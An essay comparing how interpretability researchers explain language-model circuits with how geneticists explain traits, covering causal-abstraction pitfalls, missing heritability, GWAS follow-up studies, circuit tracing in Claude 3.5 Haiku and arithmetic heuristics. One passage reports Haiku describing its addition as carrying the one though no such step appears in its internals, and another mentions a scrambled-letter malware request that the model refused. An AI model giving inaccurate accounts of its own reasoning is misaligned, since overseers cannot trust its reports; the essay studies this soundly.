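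Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and raising the second makes a plural verb more likely. "The man" gives (−1, 0) and "the woman" gives (+1, 0). Suppose also that the mapping treats the diagonal between these coordinates as a single feature, and we swap the value along it from "the woman" into "the man". The two values differ by √2, so the swap adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1). This makes a plural verb more likely, although the second coordinate was 0 in both sentences. The swapped information comes from the gender coordinate, which is only a marker, while the verb coordinate causes the effect. Neither coordinate influences the other when the model runs normally.

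If the verb coordinate needs a bigger push, the mapping has to stretch the space as well as rotate it. With a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers made the nonsensical rule work on sentences they had not used to find the mapping. They call such a combination a parasite feature.

Nobody would believe the rule about men and women, but their other example is more worrying because it looks like a discovery. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and researchers had proposed that Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, might do the same. The new mapping seemed to confirm this, since pasting in "no carry" from another sum changed the answer from 91 to 81, as the carrying algorithm predicts. But deleting the part of the activations where the mapping had found the carry barely lowered the model's accuracy on such sums, from 99.1% to 98.8%.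 Deleting random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't normally use what the mapping found, because other parts of the network could have compensated for the loss, as in the hydra effect.

The paper also offers a test that doesn't rely on deletion. The researchers moved activations to many points on the plane that the mapping had picked out and recorded how the answer changed. For the ordinary rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the parasites, the two groups of sentences were well separated, but both lay in a neutral region where the answer stayed the same. To change the answer, an intervention had to move the activations out of that region, at right angles to the direction that separated the two groups.

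### Many explanations for one small network

Even without parasites, several explanations may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted these explanations for networks small enough for a computer to check nearly every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers looked for explanations that built XOR from simpler logical steps, such as "either input is true" and "both inputs are true".

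Eighty-five subnetworks (circuits) computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 in all. A search that started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved accordingly under intervention found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

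These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so redundant neurons inflate the total. But redundancy can't explain all of the disagreement, since two different algorithms also passed. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't resolve it either, because simplicity didn't single one out in their experiments, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject an explanation.

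Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not always matter. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system by the methods of Lagrange or Hamilton, which have different basic quantities but make identical predictions, so engineers can use either. If the goal is to predict or control a network, any explanation that makes this possible is enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hold that a network contains one underlying explanation of its own behaviour, made up of its actual intermediate steps, and that interpretability should extract it. But the rival interpretations of the XOR network were all consistent with its intermediate activations, so requiring an explanation to match the intermediate steps doesn't by itself narrow the candidates to one.

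In their response to the theorem about unrestricted mappings, Geiger and colleagues compare it to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. They accept the conclusion for networks. If a mapping lets us control the network in the way the algorithm predicts, they accept that the network implements the algorithm, however contrived the mapping is. But they argue that not every true statement of this kind is a good explanation. A good explanation should help us predict what the network will do in cases we haven't examined.

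Their example is a child who can judge pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child really compares one relation with another, the same ability should work for arrows pointing up and down. Networks seem to behave this way too. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which finding an algorithm's variables inside a language model helped predict the model's answers to altered versions of a task, such as the same price comparison in Turkish lira instead of dollars. The codebook mappings fail this kind of test. A mapping that Sutter and colleagues found with one set of names no longer worked on sentences with different names.

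New inputs are therefore a good defence against codebooks, if they differ enough from the old ones. The parasite features passed tests on new sentences of the same type, so a few more examples of that type prove little. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so there is almost nothing new on which rival explanations could disagree. Because a language model has no such limit, two researchers with rival algorithms for how it adds numbers can look for a sum, or a way of writing one, on which their algorithms predict different mistakes.

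## What partial mechanisms have explained in genetics

Geneticists often have good evidence that a stretch of DNA affects a trait without knowing any of the steps in between. They have worked out some of those steps for a small number of variants, and more recently for whole groups of genes. Some critics think that genetics explains very little without such steps, and that geneticists will rarely find them for behaviour.

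### Three gaps

Geneticists call the gap between the heritability they estimate from relatives and the lower heritability they can find in DNA "missing heritability". In *Three Legs of the Missing Heritability Problem*, a 2018 conference talk, Matthews and Turkheimer argue that this numerical gap is one of three. The prediction gap is the difficulty of accurately predicting a trait from someone's DNA. The mechanism gap is the lack of "meaningful causal-mechanical stories" that link small differences in DNA to complex differences in behaviour.

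Height shows how the gaps differ. Estimates of its heritability are 88% from studies of relatives and 71% from whole-genome data, while the SNPs that individually passed the significance threshold in the largest GWAS explain about 40% of the variance. The numerical gap, between the two heritability estimates, is about 17 percentage points. The prediction gap, between the whole-genome estimate and the variance those SNPs explain, is about 31 points. The mechanism gap is a lack of knowledge about what the variants do, so we can't calculate it by subtraction.

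If larger studies closed the numerical and prediction gaps completely, geneticists would have a very long list of weights that predicted height as well as DNA can, but they couldn't learn from it what any of the variants does in a growing bone. The numerical gap is already narrowing, since the three methods compared in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* roughly agree on average heritability. There has been no similar progress on mechanism. In 2019, Reimers, Craver and colleagues wrote in *The Coherence Problem* that researchers had identified few if any causal mechanisms from the genes found by GWAS of behaviour and psychiatric disorders.

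Matthews and Turkheimer consider the problem unsolved for a trait until all three gaps are closed. Under this standard, explaining one variant in a hundred earns no credit, although such an explanation might be worth having.

### The gloomy prospect

Turkheimer expects the mechanism gap to remain, for a general reason he calls the gloomy prospect. He took the phrase from an opponent, Robert Plomin, who asked with Denise Daniels in 1987 why children in the same family are so different. They wrote that one "gloomy prospect" was that the causes were accidents, illnesses and other one-off events, which would be a dead end for research. They preferred to look for systematic causes, such as parents treating their children differently.

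Turkheimer (2000), in *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean*, argued that the gloomy prospect was true. About half the variance in behaviour comes from neither genes nor the shared family environment. He and a colleague had reviewed 43 studies that tried to trace this half to measured differences between siblings' environments, and those differences typically accounted for less than 2% of the variance.

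He expected the search for genes to go the same way. He argued that a gene affects behaviour only by interacting with other genes and with a person's surroundings, which the person partly chooses. Researchers would certainly find correlations between genes and behaviour, but these would rarely fit together into a model that later work could build on, and the more complex the behaviour, the more rarely they would do so.

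Turkheimer's warning that small correlations would change unpredictably from one study to the next has proved only partly right. Candidate-gene associations did behave that way, but many associations from large GWAS have replicated in independent data. His main claim survives, because many associations can replicate and still not form an explanation. In *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, a later interview, he accepts "explanatory pessimism" as a fair description of his view.

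Carl Craver, Mikhail Dozmorov, Mark Reimers and Kenneth Kendler replied in *Gloomy Prospects and Roller Coasters* (2020) that two problems could keep researchers from making sense of GWAS results. One is heterogeneity, when people have the same disease for different reasons, as in diabetes. A study that pools these patients will find a jumble of genes, even if each patient's illness is easy to explain. The other is complexity, when everyone's illness may develop in the same way but with too many interacting parts to follow. Sorting patients into groups might solve the first problem but not the second. For both, they recommended databases of proteins and tools for analysing networks.

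In *A method for estimating coherence of molecular mechanisms*, Dozmorov, Cresswell and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how coherent the set of genes linked to a trait is. They took the genes that GWAS had linked to each of 116 traits and diseases, and looked up which of their proteins interact. A set is coherent if its proteins interact a lot with each other and relatively little with other proteins. The researchers scaled the measure so that a random set of genes of the same size scores about 0 and a set from a known pathway or cell structure scores about 1.

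| Category | Average coherence (STRING database, high-confidence interactions) | Average coherence (BioGrid database) |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolic diseases | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Psychiatric disorders | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Intelligence-related traits | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Traits related to intelligence score lowest in both databases, as Turkheimer would predict. The contrast between metabolic and psychiatric diseases is much less secure, since it reverses in BioGrid. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a database contains only the interactions that biologists have looked for and found. Height also has low coherence, but few people would conclude that bone growth can't be explained.

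### From a variant to a gene

A GWAS usually doesn't even identify the gene through which a variant acts. More than 60% of variants associated with disease lie in regulatory elements, which are stretches of DNA that raise or lower the activity of a gene, sometimes one a long way off. Moonen, Claringbould and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function*, write that researchers have traced only a handful of such locations from the causal variant to its target gene and the relevant type of cell. They tried to do it in bulk for 14 immune diseases, using CD4+ T cells, white blood cells that help to direct the immune response. Their method had three steps:

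1. They looked for disease-associated variants in stretches of DNA that become more accessible when T cells are activated. With some additions from other sources, this gave 1,032 candidate regulatory elements.
2. They silenced each element in T cells from three healthy donors and measured which candidate genes became more or less active.
3. They silenced 7,664 genes one at a time and recorded which other genes responded.

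One element associated with Crohn's disease and two other inflammatory conditions sits inside a gene called *PDE4A*. Silencing the element lowered the activity of *TYK2*, a gene 56,000 letters away, by roughly 5%, but had no effect on *PDE4A*. Silencing *TYK2* itself reduced the activity of a well-known set of genes that respond to interferon, an immune signaling protein. Other evidence also links *TYK2* to disease. Some variants that alter the TYK2 protein protect against immune diseases, and a drug that inhibits the protein is an approved treatment for psoriasis.

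In another case, variants associated with multiple sclerosis lie inside the gene *CLEC16A* but are also associated with the activity of its neighbour *DEXI*, so it was unclear which gene mattered. Moonen and colleagues silenced three elements that contain these variants, and silencing each one changed the activity of *DEXI* but not of *CLEC16A*. Silencing *DEXI* changed the activity of the gene *SSB*, and silencing *SSB* changed the activity of 115 more genes, many of which help cells take in and use amino acids.

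The evidence for both chains is incomplete. The researchers silenced whole elements, which is a much bigger change than swapping the one letter that differs between people. The 115 genes responded when *SSB* was the direct target, and might not respond to the presumably smaller change that *DEXI* causes. Both chains also stop inside the T cell, so they don't explain how the gut becomes inflamed or a nerve is damaged. And the experiments measure gene activity, so they can't show how much of anyone's risk acts through *TYK2* or *DEXI*.

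Silencing an element changed the activity of at least one nearby gene in roughly 390 of the 1,032 cases. After the researchers excluded effects with other possible explanations, such as silencing that had spread to a neighbouring gene, 85 elements remained, so the method worked for about 8%. More of the elements may affect genes, because some might act in another type of cell or too weakly to detect.

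The full network is harder to interpret than the two chains. The 85 elements control 89 genes. Silencing those genes one at a time changed the activity of 815 others, and one more step reached 4,356 of the 7,815 genes tested, or 56%. With so many genes in reach, a path from a disease variant to a gene that seems relevant to the disease is unsurprising. It would be more convincing if the paths led to a particular biological process more often than chance would predict, and Moonen and colleagues found some cases of this after only one step. In coeliac disease, several elements led to genes for the junctions that seal the lining of the gut, which leak in people who have the disease.

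### Groups of genes instead of single ones

If a trait has thousands of variants, tracing them one by one would take a very long time. In Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease*, the geneticist Mineto Ota compares the results of association studies to a map that shows where a journey starts and ends but none of the roads. In *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the main causal pathways for three red blood cell traits. They focused on the average amount of haemoglobin per cell, known as MCH.

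The study combined data from people and from cells. The human data covered 454,787 participants in UK Biobank, a few of whom carry a rare variant that disables one copy of a given gene. Comparing carriers with everyone else shows how much losing that copy raises or lowers MCH. The cell data came from an earlier experiment on a line of leukaemia cells that resemble the precursors of red blood cells. Researchers had silenced nearly 10,000 genes, one per cell, and recorded how the activity of the other genes changed.

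The gene *HBA1* codes for part of the haemoglobin molecule. If silencing another gene in cultured cells lowers *HBA1* activity, people with a disabled copy of that other gene should have less haemoglobin per red blood cell (MCH). Of the ten genes with the largest effects on MCH in people, seven had a detectable effect on *HBA1*, all in the predicted direction.

Ota and colleagues then sorted genes into 60 programmes, groups of genes whose activity tends to rise and fall together. For each programme, they asked whether disabling its genes affects the trait, and separately whether disabling the genes that regulate it does. A simplified version of the resulting model of MCH has three parts: haemoglobin production, the cell cycle (the stages by which a cell grows and divides), and autophagy, in which a maturing red cell breaks down components it no longer needs.

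The model explains why some genes matter so much. The gene *SUPT5H* promotes haemoglobin production and holds back both autophagy and one phase of the cell cycle. All three effects raise MCH, so losing a copy of the gene should lower it a lot. People who have lost a copy do have much lower MCH, and they can develop a form of thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia.

The model also explains an exception that a list of effect sizes could only record. Most genes that raise MCH reduce the variation in size among a person's red cells, because autophagy and the cell cycle push the two traits in opposite directions. Losing a copy of the gene *CAD*, however, raises both. According to the model, *CAD* holds back both haemoglobin production, which affects only MCH, and the upkeep of precursor cells, which affects only the variation in size.

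The model gave the right direction of effect on MCH for 43 of 59 leading genes (73%), compared with about 30 expected by guessing. It still did clearly better than chance when the researchers left out each gene in turn and predicted its direction of effect from the rest.

One result shows that inferring a mechanism from activity alone can be wrong. Genes that regulate the autophagy programme had strong effects on MCH, but the genes in the programme had none on average. Ota and colleagues concluded that the activity of the programme's genes indicates the level of autophagy but does not itself affect MCH, much as a marker SNP indicates a causal variant nearby.

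The model predicts the direction of an effect better than it explains the effect's exact size. It describes groups of genes because the researchers thought current data were too weak to map every connection accurately. It also needs data from cells relevant to the trait. The leukaemia cells revealed little about other blood traits, such as the number of lymphocytes, but they provided some information about body mass index and a growth hormone signal, apparently through cell-division genes that many tissues share.

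The model is also limited because it rests on rare variants that disable genes, whereas common variants account for most of the heritability of a typical trait. A GWAS of MCH had found 634 independent signals. These were often near genes in the relevant programmes, but they were near the genes that regulate those programmes only modestly more often than chance.

### Why two methods rank genes differently

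Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies* why rare and common variants can point to different genes. They compared GWAS with burden tests, the method behind the model of MCH, which pool the rare variants that disable a gene. Across 209 traits, only 26% of the genes that passed a burden test were in the top GWAS locations. For height, the gene *NPR2* came second in the burden test, but its location came 243rd in the GWAS. The location of *HHIP* came third in the GWAS, with p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁸⁵, but the gene had essentially no signal in the burden test.

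Both genes make biological sense, so neither method is simply wrong. Spence and colleagues distinguish a gene's importance for a trait, which is the square of its effect, from its specificity, which is its importance for that trait divided by its total importance for all traits that affect survival and reproduction. Take two invented genes:

| Gene | Effect on height | Effect on each of four other traits | Importance for height | Specificity for height |
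|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4/20 = 0.2 |

Gene B matters more for height, but a burden test will tend to rank gene A higher. The expected strength of the signal is proportional to

γ² × p(1 − p)

where γ is the effect on height of disabling the gene and p is the frequency of disabling variants in the population. Natural selection keeps p low when disabling a gene does a lot of harm. In their model, p(1 − p) is proportional to the length of the gene's coding sequence divided by its total importance for all traits. The signal is therefore proportional to length times specificity, and if the genes are equally long, A's will be five times as strong as B's. Length comes in because a longer gene offers more places for a disabling mutation, which has nothing to do with height.

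A GWAS can detect gene B because it tests variants instead of whole genes. A variant in a regulatory element might change B's activity only in growing bone, and so affect height without the harm that disabling B would do elsewhere. But luck plays a large part in which variants stand out, because chance largely determines how common a variant becomes. A variant carried on half of all chromosomes contributes about five times as much variance in height as one with the same effect carried on 5%.

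Neither ranking, then, puts the genes that matter most for height at the top. This affects which mechanisms researchers find, because they start with the genes at the top of a list. Burden tests favour genes that do one job in one tissue, which are also the easiest to explain.

### Drugs as a test of partial knowledge

A drug company needs only one protein that a drug can alter to patients' benefit, even if most of the disease remains unexplained. The success rate of drugs is therefore a good test of whether a very incomplete account of a disease is useful.

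About 10% of drug programmes that enter clinical trials end in approval. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* that a drug's chance of success is 2.6 times as high if human genetic evidence links its target to the disease. If 10% of programmes without such evidence succeeded, 26% of those with it would. That would still leave about three failures for every success, but it would be a large improvement because each new drug costs more than $2 billion to develop.

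The size of the genetic effect made almost no difference, because a drug can change a protein more than a natural variant does. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol by blocking the enzyme made by the gene *HMGCR*. GWAS later found an association between that gene's location and cholesterol, but the effect of a common variant there doesn't limit what a drug can achieve. A mechanism that explains a tiny share of the variance in a population can therefore be the basis of a very effective treatment.

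Drug programs succeeded more often when there was more confidence about which gene was responsible. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, likewise found that genetic evidence more than doubled the rate of approval when the causal gene was clear. This suggests that knowing even one step of the mechanism, from the variant to the right gene, has practical value. For example, a company that chose its target by genomic position alone would have picked *PDE4A* instead of *TYK2*.

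*Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports that about 60% of the drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had genetic support, but this figure means little without knowing how many failed drugs also had it. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* is also relevant, as it reports that trials that stopped early were less likely to have genetic support, with an odds ratio of 0.73. If 20% of other trials had support, about 15% of the stopped ones would.

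A more serious worry is that most of this evidence is retrospective. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that the early studies did not select for drugs developed because of genetic evidence, so it is unclear how much a company would gain by choosing its targets this way. King and colleagues found that the advantage held for later successes, but only for genes behind single-gene disorders, where the evidence is strongest.

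### Samples or exceptions

The successful cases could be representative, in which case biologists could explain the rest given enough time, or they could be the few simple enough to explain. A longer list of successes doesn't show which is true. If only one variant in ten had an intelligible mechanism, and researchers published only the ones they could explain, every published account would still be intelligible. To distinguish the two possibilities, we need to know how many variants researchers tried to explain.

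This makes the figure of 85 elements out of 1,032 more informative than the stories of *TYK2* and *DEXI*, though it describes only the step from element to gene. The figure of 43 correct directions out of 59 is also useful because it includes the failures. Both figures are compatible with an intelligible whole that researchers have only begun to see. The best evidence for such a whole is that GWAS and burden tests on MCH mostly led to the same few biological processes, even though they ranked individual genes differently. Because the two methods have different biases, bias is unlikely to explain the agreement.

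But the researchers chose red-cell traits such as MCH because these traits matched the only genome-wide experiment of this kind published at the time. MCH is also unusually directly tied to chemistry because it is the amount of one protein, and biologists already knew which genes code for that protein. Researchers tracing the *TYK2* chain also had protective variants and an existing drug to work from.

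For traits like MCH, the evidence favours the more hopeful reading, at least for groups of genes. That evidence doesn't extend to behaviour, where Turkheimer expected intelligible cases to be rarest and where the coherence scores, though of uncertain value, are lowest for intelligence. A similar experiment on brain cells would fairly test his view for schizophrenia, and a model that correctly predicted about 73% of the directions of effect for genes not used to fit it would be strong evidence against it. For years of schooling, even that experiment would miss much of the mechanism, because DNA affects schooling partly through parents, teachers and the books a child chooses to read.

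## What partial circuits have explained in neural networks

Researchers have traced parts of how language models recall facts, add numbers and close brackets. These accounts are all incomplete, and some of the most useful results measure how much they leave out.

### How researchers test a circuit

Researchers usually identify a circuit by choosing a behaviour narrow enough to score, tracing which parts of the network influence it, dropping the parts that matter least, and intervening to test what is left. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues did this for arithmetic in several open models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. They gave the model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one part's activation with its activation on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". The part mattered if this made the original answer, 158, less likely or the other problem's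 answer, 38, more likely. They kept the most influential parts as the circuit and tested it by replacing the activations of all the other parts with their averages over many arithmetic problems.

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour without the rest of the network. Nikankin and colleagues measured this as

F = (C − B) / (M − B)

where M is the whole model's score, C is the score with only the circuit working normally, and B is the score with every part set to its average. The score is the right answer's logit (the number the model gives a token before converting these numbers into probabilities) divided by the highest logit of any token. If M is 1, B is 0.4 and C is 0.97, then F is 0.57/0.6 = 0.95. Their circuits averaged 0.96.

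This doesn't mean that the circuit alone solves 96% of the problems. If the right answer has a logit of 19.2 and a wrong one has a logit of 20, the score is 0.96, but the model gives the wrong answer.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything important to the behaviour. A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, because a network may have two routes to an answer, either of which is enough. One check is to remove the circuit and leave the rest of the network running. If the behaviour survives, the circuit has left out a second route. If the behaviour disappears, the circuit may still be missing parts that contribute to the behaviour but can't produce it without the circuit.

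The result also depends on which inputs the average is taken over. A part that signals "this is an arithmetic problem" is about equally active on every arithmetic problem, so setting it to its average over those problems changes almost nothing, and the test can't show that the circuit needs it. Setting it to its average over ordinary text would remove the signal and show that a circuit without the part is incomplete.

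### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for diagramming how a model produced one token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

The researchers first train a substitute for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It reads the residual stream and is trained to reproduce what the blocks of neurons write there, using features that are mostly inactive. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active on a typical token. For a given prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the real one, so the corrected substitute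 gives exactly the same answer as the model. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error terms. The researchers draw an arrow for each contribution to produce an attribution graph.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes those with little influence on the answer. The researchers then label the remaining features by looking at passages that activate them, and group features with similar roles by hand.

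When Haiku has to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answers "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have used the fact that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin". A direct arrow also runs from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well.

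The researchers tested this account by changing features in the original model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

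The last test is the most convincing because the California features came from a different prompt, about Oakland, and produced the specific answer that the two-step account predicts. It shows that the Texas features can determine the answer, but not how much of the original answer came through them and how much came through the shortcut.

The interventions were also strong. The researchers suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value instead of turning it off, and they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. However, they fixed their labels and groups before measuring the results, which removes one way of fitting the explanation to the data.

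### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying. Even in the successful cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it often activated features for the final rhyme before starting the second line, and changing those features changed the line. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not have planned the rhymes in the other poems, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

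Simplifying a graph also loses information. Ameisen and colleagues use a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from identified features and tokens. Error terms and deleted nodes count as unexplained. For one prompt about an acronym, the score fell as they deleted more of the graph:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
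| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The published diagrams are simpler still. They omit dull but necessary parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem", so the researchers deliberately don't measure whether the diagrams would work on their own. Nobody has therefore shown that the short account of Dallas and Austin is faithful in Nikankin and colleagues' sense.

Because the method copies the attention patterns, it can't explain why an attention head took information from one token and not another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that an induction head found the word that followed "Aunt" last time, even though this is one of the best-understood circuits in language models.

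Error terms represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They feed into features, but nothing feeds into them, so causes can't be traced back past them. In one case, of a kind safety researchers would particularly want explained, a user used scrambled letters to ask for malware and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the features for refusal.

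### Error terms and missing heritability

Ameisen and colleagues call the unexplained remainder "dark matter". It resembles missing heritability in genetics. In both cases, researchers can account for part of a total and suspect that much of the rest is too rare or too weak for their tools to detect. No transcoder so far has a feature for every concept a model represents, just as no GWAS has found every variant. Larger transcoders shrink the remainder, as larger samples shrink missing heritability.

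But geneticists had to estimate total heritability from relatives. If twin studies overestimated it, as Gusev argues, some of the missing heritability never existed. Researchers studying a model can calculate an error term exactly, as the difference between two lists of numbers they can read, so they know it is real. Geneticists also can't say how much of one person's height is unexplained, while these researchers can measure the error for each prompt and see that their explanation of the malware refusal is especially poor.

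A smaller error term doesn't guarantee a better explanation, because a transcoder could reproduce every activation on its training text and still compute it differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by making the same change in the substitute model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Larger transcoders did no better, and perhaps slightly worse. This problem resembles what Matthews and Turkheimer call the mechanism gap more than it resembles missing heritability.

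### Arithmetic as a collection of weak rules

A circuit for a skill may consist of many small rules. Nikankin and colleagues found that in arithmetic, a few attention heads bring the two numbers together at the last token, and neurons in the later layers then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each of the four operations, which makes about 3,200 neurons per operation across 16 layers.

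The researchers assigned 91% of these neurons to simple types of rule. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even or when the two numbers are equal. Many of these neurons slightly raise the logits of answers that fit their rule.

Suppose one neuron adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another to every answer from 140 to 165, and a third to every answer ending in 8. For 226 − 68, the correct answer, 158, gets three points, while 148, 152 and 168 get two each. The correct answer scores highest even though no neuron distinguishes it from all the others by itself. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

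To test it, they removed all the neurons of one type. Accuracy, initially about 95%, fell by an average of 29 points on problems that fitted the rule and by less on the others. Some accuracy remained on the problems that fitted, which is what one would expect if several rules support each answer.

The account explained the model's mistakes less well. The researchers had suspected that the model fails when too few rules apply, but the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, though those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. The 91% figure also depends on the researchers' threshold for a match and on rule types they devised by looking at the neurons.

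This is much like a polygenic trait, in which many small contributions roughly add up. The main difference is that researchers can describe what most of these neurons respond to, but don't know what most of the SNPs in a polygenic score do.

### Whether the rules form an algorithm

Later studies have found more order in the collection. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first examined how three models represent numbers. They found that each number has a position on four dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 places, and a position along a line that reflects its size. On the dial with ten places, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Moving nine places on from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of their sum, 95. They propose that models add by combining turns of this kind, an algorithm known as the Clock.

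In GPT-J, one of the three models, they replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with formulas based on the dials and the line. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. However, they couldn't isolate the proposal's central step, which combines the two numbers' positions into the position of the sum.

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how rules and positions might fit together. One route estimates the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91, so the account isn't exact. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "graph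 of heuristics" because simple rules feed into more precise ones.

When Haiku was asked how it got 95, its explanation included carrying the one, but the researchers found no such step in the graph.

Haiku also uses the feature for adding 6 and 9 when the prompt isn't a sum. The feature was active when Haiku predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the rule is stable in Woodward's sense, since the feature has the same effect in a very different setting.

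In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested stability more systematically in three Llama 3 models, using problems written in symbols, words and Python code. A compact set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from a shared circuit in the wrong state, not from separate circuits. But the neurons are in late layers and many promote the answer directly, so copying their activations may just supply the right answer. The experiment doesn't show what went wrong earlier in the failed run.

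Other researchers divide the task by digit position. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a number such as 347 as a single token.

Some of these disagreements may be about the level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, studied small networks trained only to add numbers on a dial. Earlier researchers had found what looked like different algorithms in such networks, including the Clock and the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues argue that all of them carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of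 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

The neurons in these networks work roughly like such conditions. The number of distinct frequencies (kinds of dial) that a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the dial's size, so squaring the size doubles the number of frequencies. A bag of rules at the level of neurons can therefore be a compact algorithm at a higher level. These networks had only one task, though, and nobody has shown that a language model's rules reduce to a similarly compact algorithm.

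### What an account of many rules would contain

If a skill depends on thousands of rules, a good account of it might look like Ota and colleagues' model of haemoglobin, which groups genes into programmes instead of tracing each one. The account would list the types of rule, explain how they combine, and report how much of the skill remains when the described rules replace the network's neurons.

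An explanation of how a model subtracts should also predict its mistakes, because every correct method of subtraction gives the same right answers. Nikankin and colleagues built their circuits from problems that the model solved correctly, and their analysis of its errors was the weakest part of their account. Their account would be much more convincing if it predicted which problems the model gets wrong and what it answers instead.

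Arithmetic is also unusually easy to study, because researchers can plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues report that they made numerous mistakes when they labelled features only from passages of ordinary text, such as thinking that the feature for adding 6 and 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. There is no complete list of requests a model might refuse, so similar mistakes about refusal features would be harder to catch.

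### Training networks to have smaller circuits

Researchers can also train a network whose circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such networks on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

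They then chose 20 simple tasks in which the model picks between two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right token. Everything outside the circuit stayed fixed at its average over the whole training text, the stricter kind of average.

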